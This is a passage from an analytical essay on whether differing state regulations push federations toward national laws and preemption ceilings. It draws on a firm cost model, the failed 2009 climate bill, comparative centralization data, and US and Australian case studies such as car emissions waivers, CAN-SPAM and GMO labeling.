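where *f* is the fixed cost of lawyers, tests and paperwork for each distinct rule, *n* is the number of distinct rules, *c* is the cost of each point of strictness, and *s* is the strictness of the strictest rule. A central ceiling that replaces all the state rules would cost *f* + (*c* × *e*), where *e* is the strictness the firm expects. The firm gains from the ceiling, on average, if

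***e* < *s* + (*f* ÷ *c*) × (*n* − 1)**

Let *f* be $2 million and *c* be $1 million, and let strictness range from 0 to 10. The firm thinks a central rule is equally likely to have a strictness of 4 or 10. The expected strictness is 7, so the expected cost is $9 million, but the actual cost would be either $6 million or $12 million.

| State rules | Distinct rules | Strictest rule | Yearly cost | Expected gain from a ceiling |
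|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state has a rule | 1 | 6 | $8 million | −$1 million |
| Ten states have the same rule | 1 | 6 | $8 million | −$1 million |
| Two states have different rules | 2 | 6 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Ten states have different rules | 10 | 6 | $26 million | $17 million |
| Ten states have the same strict rule | 1 | 9 | $11 million | $2 million |

When nine more states copy the first state's rule, the firm's cost stays at $8 million and it still has no reason to ask for a central rule. When the nine states write their own rules instead, the cost rises by $18 million, even if none is stricter than the first, and the firm would welcome even the harsher of the two central rules. Copied rules also create some demand for a central rule if they are strict enough, as the last row shows, but much less than differing rules do.

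With only two different rules, the firm has a harder choice. A central rule saves it $1 million on average, but if that rule turns out to be the harsh one, the firm pays $12 million instead of $10 million. A cautious firm might wait for a legislature it trusts more. A firm that expects many more states to pass rules might not wait, because it should count those future rules as well as the ones already in force.

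A floor would not help this firm. If the ten differing rules stayed in force and the central government added a floor at strictness 4, the firm would face an eleventh set of paperwork and a yearly cost of $28 million. So a company that calls for "a national standard" almost certainly means a ceiling, even if it does not use the word.

The model assumes that a heater built to the strictest standard satisfies every other state, but two states may have contradictory requirements, and then the firm needs two products. It also leaves out the possibility that ten states adopt the same text but apply it in ten different ways, in which case copying saves the firm less than the table shows.

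States have their own reasons to copy each other's rules. According to *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article, a state that adopts an established rule can learn from the experience of others, corporations ask for rules they already know, and compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them. The article adds that mainstream rules lower the risk of federal intervention. One reason, under the heater model, is that a state that copies its neighbors gives firms little new to complain about to the federal government.

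### When both camps turn to Congress

DeShazo and Freeman explained how state rules can lead both sides to turn to Congress at once. Their example was climate change in 2007, when many states were active and the federal government did little. Various states set targets for renewable electricity, capped emissions from power plants, joined regional trading programs, restricted emissions from cars or set up emissions registries. Power companies and car makers, whose industries produced most of the country's greenhouse gases, faced something close to the ten differing rules in the heater example.

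The campaigners' reasons for wanting a federal law were less obvious. DeShazo and Freeman did not think the usual accounts of a race to the bottom or spillovers between states applied to climate change. But supporters of regulation were still dissatisfied with state programs. DeShazo and Freeman describe environmentalists and state and local governments as wanting federal standards to solve a collective action problem and spread the cost. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so a state acting alone pays for its own cuts and can do little about the total. The two camps wanted a federal law for different reasons, and DeShazo and Freeman called the point where their demands met the "regulatory sweet spot".

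DeShazo and Freeman also tried to explain what kind of law the camps would support. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. Environmentalists often dislike trading when a pollutant harms people nearby, because a dirty plant can buy permits and keep polluting its neighborhood. Greenhouse gases do not have significant local effects of that kind, so environmentalists were more willing than usual to accept trading. Industry liked trading because companies could make the cheapest cuts first. They concluded that American climate legislation was "likely to soon contain a cap-and-trade regime".

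### The climate bill of 2009

A test of the forecast soon came in 2009, when the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 to pass the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have created a national cap-and-trade program. As Johnston recounts, the bill died in the Senate. Senators drafted their own versions, but Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a floor vote. No later Congress has enacted a national cap-and-trade program for greenhouse gases.

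DeShazo and Freeman correctly predicted the demand and the kind of bill it would produce, but they were wrong about its enactment. The case reached only the formal proposal stage of the four-stage scale, although the bill passed one chamber of Congress.

Some power did move to the federal government by another route. Massachusetts and other states had sued the EPA for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2007 the Supreme Court decided that the Clean Air Act already covered those gases. The EPA then issued federal rules without a new statute. Because the states relied on a court and an existing law, they did not need industry's support or a majority in Congress. This route had limits too, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* the Court rejected the agency's broadest approach to power plants.

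#### Floor or ceiling

Companies wanted the federal law to limit how strict state rules could be, while many campaigners wanted it to set only a minimum and worried about losing state programs. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar/Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* warned that Congress was slowly moving toward climate legislation that could undo what states and cities had already done.

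The House bill was a compromise between the two sides. It would have suspended state caps, from 2012 through 2017, on the emissions it covered, but left states free to use many other kinds of climate rule. Companies would have had fewer separate rules to follow. A broader limit on state rules would have helped industry more, but it would have lost votes among supporters of state action.

According to Good Authority's *Both Democrats and Republicans care about states' rights when it suits them*, Republicans are more likely to enact ceilings and Democrats are much more likely to enact floors. A federal system may sharpen such disputes between the parties. Gordon and Landa (2020), in *National Conflict in a Federal System*, use a formal model to show that people can be more polarized over national policy in a federal system than in a unitary one, even when their preferences are the same in both.

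This disagreement cannot fully explain the bill's failure, because the House had found a compromise that a majority could accept. The bill failed in a chamber with different rules and a different balance of regions.

#### Veto points

A veto point is a stage where someone can stop a bill. The climate bill had to pass committees and a floor vote in each chamber, and then needed the president's signature. In the Senate it also needed sixty of a hundred votes to end debate, so forty-one senators could block it. Demand from both camps helps only if it produces enough support at each of these points.

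By Johnston's figures, coal supplied well over 95 percent of the electricity generated in Wyoming and West Virginia in 2002, and more than half in another eighteen states. Those twenty states elected forty senators, one short of the number needed to block a bill. Coal supplied less than a quarter in only nine states. A price on carbon would have raised power costs most in the coal states, and Johnston argues that it would have favored states that relied on hydroelectric or nuclear power. He thinks the bill failed because most states expected to lose in the short term and none could expect an early benefit to its climate.

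Regional interest is somewhat hard to separate from party in this account. Republicans mostly represented the regions that stood to lose, and Johnston cites a study in which ideology helped predict votes on the 2009 bill. Indiana's two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, voted for a climate bill in 2003 although their state was likely to lose from it. But party doesn't explain every vote either, because ten Democrats voted against an earlier climate bill in the Senate.

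The outcome also suggests that the United States and the EU differ less than Scharpf's joint-decision trap implies. State governments have no vote in Congress, but each state has two seats in the Senate, where the sixty-vote rule lets a large minority of senators block a bill. A subject can be almost as hard to centralize in Washington as in Brussels if the costs fall heavily on twenty states.

The water pollution law of 1972 had passed the same two chambers almost unanimously. It offered federal money to nearly every state, whereas under the climate bill many of them would have paid for a benefit shared with the rest of the world. California and a group of northeastern states went ahead with their own emissions caps, and power companies still faced different rules in different states.

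## Two centuries of centralization in six federations

The 2009 climate bill failed, but over longer periods national governments have taken over much lawmaking from their states. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019) measured this shift in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, covering Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States from each federation's founding to 2010. Dardanelli notes in *De/Centralisation in Federations* that earlier comparisons either covered two or three countries or relied on budget figures, such as the states' share of public spending. Budget figures are a poor guide to who decides, because a state may spend heavily as the central government's agent.

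The researchers chose these six federations because they are long-established, constitutionally stable and continuously democratic. For dates ten years apart, they graded lawmaking and administration separately in each of the twenty-two policy fields, on a seven-point scale where higher grades mean more power for the states. They added five grades for money: how much of its revenue a state raises itself, what limits it faces in doing so, how much of its revenue comes from conditional grants, how strict the conditions are, and how freely it can borrow. Each federation has forty-nine grades per date. Germany and India each have seven dates and the United States has twenty-three. The six federations have 3,871 grades in total, which the researchers published as the *De/Centralisation Dataset 1790-2010* (2019).

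### Where lawmaking moved

In Australia and Switzerland, every change in a lawmaking grade was toward the central government, as were 89 percent of the changes in the United States.

| Federation | Founded | Lawmaking at the start | What happened by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1789 | Highly decentralized | Steady, deep centralization |
| Switzerland | 1848 | Highly decentralized | Steady, deep centralization |
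| Canada | 1867 | Fairly centralized | Decentralization until about 1950, then some centralization |
| Australia | 1901 | Decentralized, but less than the two oldest | Steady, deep centralization |
| Germany | 1949 | Slightly more centralized than Canada | Early centralization, slight reversal after 1980 |
| India | 1950 | Slightly more centralized than Canada | Early centralization, slight reversal after 1980 |

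By 2010, five of the six federations had an average lawmaking grade of about 3, which means the central government predominates. Canada was a full point less centralized.

More than 75 percent of the changes in lawmaking grades were a single point, for example from "almost exclusively" the states to "predominantly" the states, and whole fields rarely moved at once. Changes were concentrated in some decades, such as the 1870s in Switzerland, the 1930s in the United States and the 1970s in Australia, but many also happened at other times. The two world wars cannot fully explain centralization, because Switzerland and the United States had already centralized noticeably in the later nineteenth century.

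The largest shifts in lawmaking were in social welfare, environmental protection and agriculture. Centralization was most consistent across the six countries in economic activity, environmental protection, health care and social welfare. This pattern partly reflects where power began. Environmental protection had more room to centralize because it started almost entirely with the states, while defense and foreign affairs hardly moved because the central governments already controlled them. The states have kept most of their power over schools and policing.

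Central governments gained this power in different ways. Switzerland mostly amended its constitution, while court rulings were crucial in the United States. The Australian and American federal governments also increased their own revenue, then used conditional grants to limit what the states could decide.

### Central laws that states carry out

Central governments took over much less administration than lawmaking. Mueller and Fenna (2022), in *Dual versus Administrative Federalism*, used the same dataset to study this gap. In dual federalism, each level of government carries out its own laws. In administrative federalism, the central government makes the law and the states carry it out. To place a country between these two models, Mueller and Fenna subtracted its lawmaking grade from its administration grade in each field and averaged the results. American agriculture in 2010, for example,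 scored 2 for lawmaking and 3 for administration, a gap of 1.

The gap widened over time in every federation except Germany, where it had been large from the beginning. It widened most in Switzerland, which was once as dual as the United States and is now as administrative as Germany. Mueller and Fenna explain the Swiss change as a series of bargains. Any new federal power needs a constitutional amendment, which must win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. National politicians reduced opposition by letting the cantons apply the new laws. For example, when Switzerland adopted a single civil code and a single criminal code, the cantons kept running the courts and the police. The new powers also looked cheap because the cantons bore the running costs, for which the federal government often compensated them with a share of its tax revenue.

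Bargains like these might avoid the kind of veto that stopped the American climate bill. A state government may be less resistant to losing lawmaking power if it keeps its staff and receives some money. American states often got a worse deal, taking on new federal duties with little or no added influence over federal policy.

Mueller and Fenna's results rest on the same grades as the original project, so they don't independently confirm its findings. Mueller and Fenna also count all twenty-two fields equally, giving language policy as much weight as health care.

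### Causes that work together

One of Dardanelli and colleagues' hypotheses was close to this claim. As technology improves and people and firms become more mobile, one state's decisions affect more people in other states. Regional markets merge into one, and business groups tend to prefer a single federal policy to many state policies. Pressure for uniform rules can lead to central legislation, but states can also coordinate among themselves. In 1999, for example, Congress threatened to create a national licensing system for insurance agents unless at least twenty-six states adopted uniform licensing within three years, and thirty-five did.

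Five of the six histories broadly fit the hypothesis, but the details vary. Motor vehicles led to more central control of road transport in Australia and the United States but not in Canada. Changes in the media accompanied centralization in Switzerland, while the German Länder responded by cooperating to harmonize their rules. *Dynamic De/Centralization in Switzerland, 1848-2010* (Dardanelli and Mueller, 2019) lists market integration, modernization, a shift in what people identified with, and new expectations of government among the main causes of the Swiss change.

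Other explanations did better or worse:

- **National identity** had strong support. Power moved up more easily where people identified with the federation as a whole.
- **Expectations of government** also had support, because voters came to want similar public services throughout the country.
- **Courts** strongly influenced the course of events in Australia, Canada and the United States. But judges seldom stray far from public opinion or from what most elected politicians want, so some of their influence may really belong to voters.
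- **Wars and economic crises** mattered less than many scholars had thought. Many steps toward centralization happened without one, and governments sometimes gave back powers they had taken in wartime.
- **Party politics** had a weaker effect than expected. Parties of the left centralized somewhat more, but parties of the right rarely tried seriously to decentralize.

Constitutional design made little difference to how much the federations centralized. Australia and Switzerland both centralized a great deal even though they require a referendum to amend the constitution. The Canadian provinces kept more authority than the American states, even though the states hold the powers that their constitution leaves unassigned and the provinces do not. None of the hypotheses concerned state governments that vote on federal laws, as the German Länder do, so the results neither confirm nor refute Scharpf's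 joint-decision trap.

Dardanelli and colleagues concluded that no single cause explains the differences between countries. A cause may have a strong effect in one federation and none in another, depending on the other conditions present. In their account, economic and social change shapes what the public wants from each level of government, and politicians respond. The United States and Switzerland have very different institutions, but both had an integrated economy and strong identification with the federation, and both centralized deeply.

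#### Canada

Canada began as the most centralized of the four older federations and ended as the least centralized of all six. Across lawmaking and administration, as many changes shifted power to the provinces as to the center, and the net result was slight decentralization. The largest change by far was in employment relations, where the provinces gained power. The provinces have also kept an unusually large amount of authority over finance and securities.

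The project's main explanation is that Canada contains two national communities, and that many people in Quebec regard their province as a nation. Language differences alone would not have been enough, since Switzerland also has several languages, and Dardanelli and Mueller found that its French-speaking minority came to favor centralization. Canada's provinces are also few, mostly large, and governed by powerful executives.

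Canada fits the claim awkwardly. A supporter could reply that its provinces are less economically integrated with one another than the states of the other federations, so there was less pressure for central rules. That may be true, but Quebec's sense of nationhood would predict the same result, and a single country's experience is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Employment relations are harder for a supporter to explain, because Hayek thought a limit on working hours was the kind of rule a single state would struggle to keep.

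### Five more federations

In *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations* (2023), Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues extended the project to Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan, which have all alternated between democratic and authoritarian government. They graded each country for every year up to 2020.

Lawmaking became more centralized over the long run in all five. The average grade fell by 2.38 points in Argentina but by only 0.36 in Pakistan. The researchers consider this consistent with an effect of modernization, but they had no comparable measure of modernization to test this with. Argentina also started as the most decentralized of the five, so it had the most room to centralize.

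Power also moved down. The older democracies mostly centralized in a fairly straight line, while these five went through cycles, according to the Centre on Constitutional Change's *Federalism and Regime Change* (2024). All five were less centralized in policy in 2020 than in 1970, though the comparison makes decentralization look a little stronger than it was, because authoritarian governments ruled all five in 1970. But the end of authoritarian rule can't explain every reversal. Argentina's authoritarian regime of 1955 to 1957 returned policy powers to the provinces after the deeply interventionist government of Juan Perón.

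Ideology helps explain such cases. Governments that wanted to direct economic development tended to centralize, whether democratic or not, while free-market governments in Latin America handed back mainly administrative powers. This fits Mises's view that intervention in business and central power grow together. It doesn't confirm his explanation, because a government that wants to direct the economy can centralize without waiting for state rules to fail.

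Quebec's threat to secede seems to have restrained the Canadian government, but Nigeria and Pakistan became more centralized after Biafra and Bangladesh tried to secede. Dardanelli and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the latter two attempts led to war.

### What this proves for the claim

These studies show that lawmaking power in long-lived federations usually shifts to the national government, as the claim predicts, but not that state regulation caused the shift.

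The grades measure how free the states were to make law, not what they did with that freedom. A 6 for environmental protection could describe a country where every state had strict pollution laws or one where only three states had any. The ten-year intervals also hide the order of events. If a state passed a law in 1962 and the federal government followed in 1968, both would fall between the grades for 1960 and 1970, and the grades would be the same if the federal law had come first. Failed proposals don't affect the grades, so the dataset cannot show how often state rules create a demand for central rules that are never enacted, as with the climate bill.

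The list of fields that centralized doesn't settle the matter either. Dardanelli and colleagues had predicted that technology, mobility and market integration would centralize defense, economic regulation, education, environmental protection, finance, law, the media and transport. Of the three fields with the largest shifts in lawmaking, they had predicted only environmental protection. Social welfare fits better with voters' rising expectations of government. Those expectations would explain environmental protection and economic regulation equally well, though these two fields seem to support the claim best. Agriculture perhaps supports the claim, since Hayek argued that a state with open borders could no longer protect its farmers by restricting supply.

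The project's conclusions count against war and party politics as the main causes of centralization, but they rest on a qualitative reading of six countries with many possible causes. The researchers write that they only "scratched the surface" of why particular steps occurred, and they call for close studies of individual steps.

### A comparison that could test it

A better test would compare industries within one country. For each industry, researchers would record when each state adopted a rule, how much the states' rules differed, when the central government adopted its own, and how much of the industry's output crosses state borders. Industries in the same country and year are subject to the same government and the same wars, so neither can easily explain why one industry got a central law and another did not.

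The table gives invented results for such a study. Each figure is the percentage of industries that came under a central law within twenty years.

| | States had already adopted rules | States had no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Industries that compete across state borders, such as heater making | 40 | 20 |
| Mostly local industries, such as hairdressing | 15 | 10 |

Among industries that compete across borders, those with state rules were 20 percentage points more likely to get a central law. Some of that difference may reflect public anger at an industry, which can produce both state and central laws. Anger would presumably have a similar effect on local industries, where the difference is only 5 points. If so, the remaining 15 points are the estimated effect of state rules when borders are open. If the difference had been 20 points for both groups, state rules would still predict central laws,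 but open borders would not be the reason.

The researchers would still have to allow for shocks that hit some industries harder than others, as a war affects steel more than hairdressing. States may also avoid regulating industries that can easily relocate. If so, the strongest effect of open borders would appear in the column for industries without state rules. The researchers could find some evidence of this restraint in failed state bills and the debates over them.

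Separating location rules from market-access rules would also help. If open borders are weakening state rules, central laws should come after location rules, and states and campaigners who want a floor should be the ones asking for them. If firms are seeking defensive preemption, central laws should come after differing market-access rules, and the firms should be asking for a ceiling. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to read hearings and petitions as well as statutes, for dozens of industries over many decades. Histories of single industries are a weaker test, but they can show which law came first and who asked for the next one.

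## State rules that were followed by national law

States regulated cars, commercial email, genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and Australian companies before national laws covered them. The order of events is clear in each case, but whether the state rules led to the national law is harder to establish. The best evidence is what legislators and witnesses said at the time, or a state rule that was about to take effect while the national legislature was debating.

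### Car emissions

California set the first emission standards for cars in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), a 1959 state law required the director of public health to decide by February 1960 how much exhaust pollution was compatible with public health. The California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) shows that the state created a board in 1960 to test and certify control devices. In 1961 it mandated the first device, a system that returns gases leaking from an engine's cylinders to be burned. The mandate took effect for domestic cars in 1963. Controls on exhaust itself became compulsory with the 1966 model year, according to Ate Up With Motor's *A Summary of Early U.S. Emissions Standards*, a history written for car enthusiasts.

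These were market-access rules, since they covered new cars on sale in California.

Congress first authorized national standards for new vehicles in an act of October 20, 1965. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* traces that decision mainly to the testimony of James Quigley, an assistant secretary in the federal health department. Quigley asked senators to picture Delaware, Maryland, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia each passing a different law. If you were a manufacturer trying to satisfy them all, he said, you "would go out of your mind". That patchwork did not yet exist, and California was still the only state with final standards in March 1966, five months after the act. The testimony is therefore good evidence that the prospect of differing state rules influenced Congress, although Quigley was a federal official describing a manufacturer's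 position as he imagined it.

By 1967, witnesses told Congress, several states were preparing their own emission standards. Car makers asked for a single national standard, and the health department asked Congress to preempt state standards explicitly. The Senate committee found that differing standards would disrupt the industry and raise prices. The House committee added that manufacturers plan far in advance and need consistent answers about what the law will require. On November 21, 1967 (U.S. Code 2011), Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles.

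This is about as direct as such evidence gets, since both committees named differing state rules as the reason for the ceiling. Differing state rules explain the ceiling better than they explain the national standards. Smog was a reason for national standards whatever the states did, and in 1965 Congress had authorized them without explicitly forbidding state standards.

#### The exception for California

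The first plan in 1967 was to preempt all fifty states. California's members of Congress persuaded their colleagues to make an exception, citing the state's unusually bad air and its early work on pollution controls. The resulting clause directs the federal government to waive preemption, on certain conditions, for any state that had adopted its own standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done.

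Congress extended the exception to other states in 1977 because many were failing to meet federal air quality deadlines and wanted cleaner cars. A state could adopt California's standards if its version was identical and gave manufacturers two years' notice. In 1990 Congress added that no state could use this power to create a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one. A federal appeals court wrote in 1996 that manufacturers had to meet two standards, rather than the 51 they had feared or the one they had sought.

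In the heater model's terms, Congress fixed the number of distinct rules at two, however many states joined California. By 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's regulator estimates that, together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of new cars and other light vehicles registered in 2023. *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law* (Engel 2006) recommends this sort of design more widely. Engel suggests that when a country wants uniformity, its legislature might let the states develop the standard instead of imposing one.

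The Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits on factories than the federal ones. Glicksman, in *From Cooperative to Inoperative Federalism*, finds that most federal pollution laws of that period gave states the same freedom. For cars, however, the Act bars states from setting stricter standards, with one exception. The theory of defensive preemption would predict this difference, since limits on factories are location rules and car standards are market-access rules.

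#### The waiver in late 2026

Since 1967 California has made more than a hundred requests for waivers and similar permissions, and the EPA has refused only one, in 2008. The agency also withdrew one in 2019. In June 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent agency rules by simple majorities. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Congress revoked three waivers, which covered a rule phasing out sales of new gasoline cars by 2035, a rule requiring more zero-emission trucks, and limits on nitrogen oxides from trucks.

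California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that the Congressional Review Act does not apply to a waiver because a waiver is an order granting permission to one applicant, not a rule. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge appeared open to dismissing at least some of their claims, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*.

In June 2026 the EPA relabeled four more waivers as rules and sent them to Congress, which could then cancel those too. Some dated back to 2009, and the EPA had said in all four that they were not rules (Mondaq, *Clearing The Air*). In July the agency relabeled another two, for harbor craft and for ships in port. On September 2 Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the agency to withdraw or correct the new labels while California's lawsuit continued (California Attorney General's Office, 2026,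 *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack*). The administration appealed, and in late October it argued that the judge had intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). On November 2 oil and gas groups asked the appeals court to reverse her order (Setty, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*).

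None of these moves repealed the statutory power to grant waivers. The dispute is over how much California can do with it in practice. If the 2025 revocations survive, states will be unable to enforce the gasoline phase-out, and there is no federal one to replace it. That would be close to what Nash called null preemption.

Industry's demands have also changed since 1967. Random Lengths News' *Court Stops Trump's EPA From Trying To Kill California's Clean Air Regulations* (2026) quotes Judge Howell as saying that two trade associations of fuel producers and sellers had resisted California's waivers "at every turn". Fuel companies don't have to design cars to two standards, but they lose sales when cars burn less fuel. They therefore object to the strictness of California's rules, and would still object if every state adopted them.

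### Commercial email

Nevada passed the first state law on unsolicited commercial email in 1997. By late 2003 more than thirty states had one. Some laws only forbade false sender information, while others required a label such as "ADV:" in the subject line or a way for recipients to refuse further messages.

California already had a law, but on September 23, 2003, its governor signed a much stricter one. It would have banned unsolicited advertisements sent from California or to a California address unless the recipient had agreed to receive them. Recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident. The law was to take effect on January 1, 2004.

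A car maker can send different cars to different states, but a marketer often cannot tell from an email address whether its owner lives in California. The safe course would have been to treat everyone on the mailing list as Californian. Large marketers and internet companies supported a national law that would replace the state laws.

President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, 84 days after California's governor signed the state law. The federal act took effect on January 1, 2004, the date set for the state law. It lets a business send advertisements until the recipient opts out, so it was more lenient than California's law on the central question. The act displaced state laws specific to commercial email, except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. States kept their general laws on fraud, trespass and computer crime, and their attorneys general may sue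 spammers under the federal act.

Congress wrote in the findings of the CAN-SPAM Act that many states had passed spam laws with different requirements, and that law-abiding businesses could hardly know which ones applied because an email address does not specify a location. This is direct evidence that differing state rules in general influenced Congress, but the evidence for the influence of California's law in particular is weaker. Senators Conrad Burns and Ron Wyden had introduced the bill in April 2003, five months before California acted, and many voters in other states were also angry about spam. California's deadline may well have hurried the final votes, but the findings do not mention it.

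### Labels on genetically modified food

In 2005, Alaska required labels on genetically modified fish. Connecticut in 2013 and Maine in early 2014 passed broader laws requiring labels on genetically modified food, but each law would take effect only after enough other states in the region had passed something similar. Vermont's governor signed a labeling law on May 8, 2014, that had no such condition and would apply from July 1, 2016.

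Food makers sued, and in April 2015 a federal judge declined to block the law. They had also been asking Congress to ban state labeling requirements. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have displaced state laws and left labeling voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, with 48 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed.

Vermont has fewer than 650,000 people, and a food company could have stopped selling there. Some products left the state, but several of the largest companies chose to label nationwide. General Mills announced its decision two days after the Senate vote, saying it could not practically run one labeling system for Vermont and another for everyone else. For those companies, Vermont's law had become a de facto standard, meaning one state's rule that firms follow everywhere because following several different rules costs more. In the heater example,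 small states would struggle to impose requirements with a large fixed cost, assuming each maker had to recover that cost from sales in the state. A food company, however, could spread the cost of new labels over its national sales.

The Senate passed a compromise on July 7, 2016, six days after Vermont's law took effect. The House followed a week later, and President Barack Obama signed the act on July 29. Industry gave up voluntary labeling and accepted a national disclosure requirement. Campaigners had wanted plain words on the package, but the act also let companies use a symbol or a digital code that shoppers scan with a phone. States may adopt only requirements identical to the federal one.

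Of the American cases, this one has the clearest deadline. Senators rejected a federal ceiling on state rules in March and accepted one in July, and they debated both bills with the effective date of Vermont's law in mind. Pat Roberts, the chair of the Senate agriculture committee, presented the compromise as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Only one state had a binding rule in force, however, and Congress was responding to that rule and to the others it expected.

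The act removed state authority immediately but gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the federal standard. Companies did not have to comply until January 1, 2022, so for more than five years food makers had no duty to label under either state or federal law. Enforcement is also weak, because the department can audit a company's records and publish the results but cannot order a recall.

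### Toxic chemicals

In chemical regulation, the national law came first. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, but the EPA restricted very few chemicals under it. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, and the agency seldom tried again.

States regulated some chemicals that national law did not. In 2003 California banned two flame retardants used in furniture and electronics. In 2008 Maine and Washington passed laws on chemicals in children's products, and starting in 2009 several states banned the plastic ingredient BPA from baby bottles. The rules covered different chemicals and products, and some required companies to remove a chemical while others only required them to report it.

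The American Chemistry Council, which represents the large chemical makers, had opposed major reform for years but endorsed it in 2009. Environmental groups had long wanted a stronger federal law, though they disagreed about how much state authority to give up for it. DeShazo and Freeman had expected industry and environmental interests to align in this way on climate change, and on chemicals the alignment produced a statute. The House approved the final bill 403 to 12, and Obama signed it on June 22, 2016, thirteen years after California's ban.

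The act preempts state law one chemical at a time. It requires the EPA to evaluate the riskiest chemicals first. Once the agency restricts a chemical or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally may not restrict it to address the same risks. They also may not adopt new restrictions on most chemicals while the agency is studying them, which can take about three years. But restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016, remain in force, as do measures under state laws that were in effect on August 31, 2003. The second exemption protects California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. States can still require companies to report information, and they can apply to the EPA for waivers.

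Those dates prove that the drafters had state laws in mind when they divided up authority, but not that state laws caused the reform. The act's findings, which date from 1976, do not mention differing state rules, and the failure of the old law was reason enough to replace it. State rules more plausibly explain why chemical makers stopped resisting reform. Without those rules, a law that hardly restricted anything would have suited the industry well enough.

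### Company law in Australia

Australia's six states already had company laws from their time as separate British colonies when they federated in 1901. The constitution gave the national parliament power over some kinds of corporation, but the extent of that power was uncertain. A company formed in one state could do business in the others, but differences between the state laws made this inconvenient.

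The Australian states dealt with this by agreeing to pass nearly uniform companies acts in 1961 and 1962, but the acts diverged as each state amended its own. In the early 1980s the states joined the national government in a closer scheme, under which every state applied the same code. The national government tried to take over company law with a 1989 act, but three states challenged it, and in 1990 the High Court ruled that the national parliament had no power to legislate for the formation of companies. From 1991 each state instead applied a text written by the national parliament, and a national commission enforced it.

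Two further High Court decisions damaged that arrangement. In 1999, in *Re Wakim*, the court held that states could not give federal courts the power to decide cases under state law, which left much of the company litigation in those courts without a valid basis. In 2000, in *R v Hughes*, the court cast doubt on the power of national officials to prosecute offenses under the scheme. The constitution lets a state refer a subject to the national parliament, and by 2001 all six had referred company law. The Corporations Act took effect on July 15, 2001.

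The direct evidence here does not favor the claim. The explanatory memorandum to the 2001 bill gives the court decisions as the reason for the change, and by then the states had been applying the same text for a decade. Differences between state laws can explain why business and governments wanted uniformity in 1961, but not why legal authority moved forty years later. For most of those forty years, copying gave companies much of the uniformity they wanted while the states kept the power to legislate.

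The Australian states also gave up less than the American states did. They can end the referral, and an agreement with the national government gives them a vote on some kinds of amendment. They still have their own laws for many clubs, charities and cooperatives. Each Australian state had to pass its own law before it lost this power, whereas no American state could have refused the CAN-SPAM Act.

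### How the cases compare

The delays in the table run from the first state rule of the relevant kind to the central law, counting calendar years.

| | Cars | Commercial email | Food labels | Chemicals | Company law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state rule | California, 1959 | Nevada, 1997 | Connecticut, 2013 | California, 2003 | In force at federation, 1901 |
| State rules before the central law | One in force, several in preparation | More than 30, differing | Three, one of them binding | Many, differing | Six, using the same text |
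| Who asked for it | Car makers and the health department | Marketers and internet companies | Food makers | Chemical makers and environmental groups | Business and the national government |
| Central law | 1965; ceiling in 1967 | 2003 | 2016 | 2016 | 2001 |
| Delay | 6 years; 8 to the ceiling | 6 years | 3 years | 13 years | 100 years |
| Floor or ceiling | Ceiling, with an exception | Ceiling, except on deception | Ceiling | Ceiling, one chemical at a time | One national code |
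| What states kept | California's standards and identical copies | Rules on deception; general laws | Identical rules | Older rules, reporting, waivers | Power to end the referral |
| Evidence that state rules caused it | Testimony and committee reports | Findings in the statute | Vermont's effective date | Mostly inference | Points to court rulings instead |

The delay depends heavily on which state rule counts as the first. Starting from California's strict 2003 law would shorten the email delay from six years to less than three months, and starting from Proposition 65 would lengthen the chemicals delay to thirty years. For cars, the National Academies say that California began regulating in 1957, which would add two years. The length of the delay is also a poor measure of urgency. The two fastest national responses came when a strict state rule was about to bind national sellers or had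 just done so.

In all four American cases, the product was sold nationwide, organized companies could speak for the sellers, and state rules either differed or were about to take effect. Email fits the second feature least well because anyone can send an advertisement, but the companies lobbying Congress were large and few. Australian company law shares only the national market and the organized business interest.

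The main state rules in the American cases were market-access rules, and industry asked for a national law because they were effective. None of the cases began with a state rule that open borders had weakened. The cases support the claim's prediction that power will move upward, but it moved through defensive preemption rather than the route Hayek described. All four national laws limited how strict states could be.

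The cases were chosen because a national law followed, so they cannot show how often state rules lead to one. The electricity industry had the same three features before the 2009 climate bill, but the Senate never passed the bill.

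## State rules that stayed in place, and what held them there

American states still write most of the rules on data breaches, consumer privacy and insurance, and Canadian provinces still regulate the sale of shares and bonds. Companies in all four fields do business across state or provincial borders, and many have asked for a single national law. Their requests led to bills, committee votes and, in Canada, two Supreme Court rulings, but not to a general national law.

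### Data-breach notices

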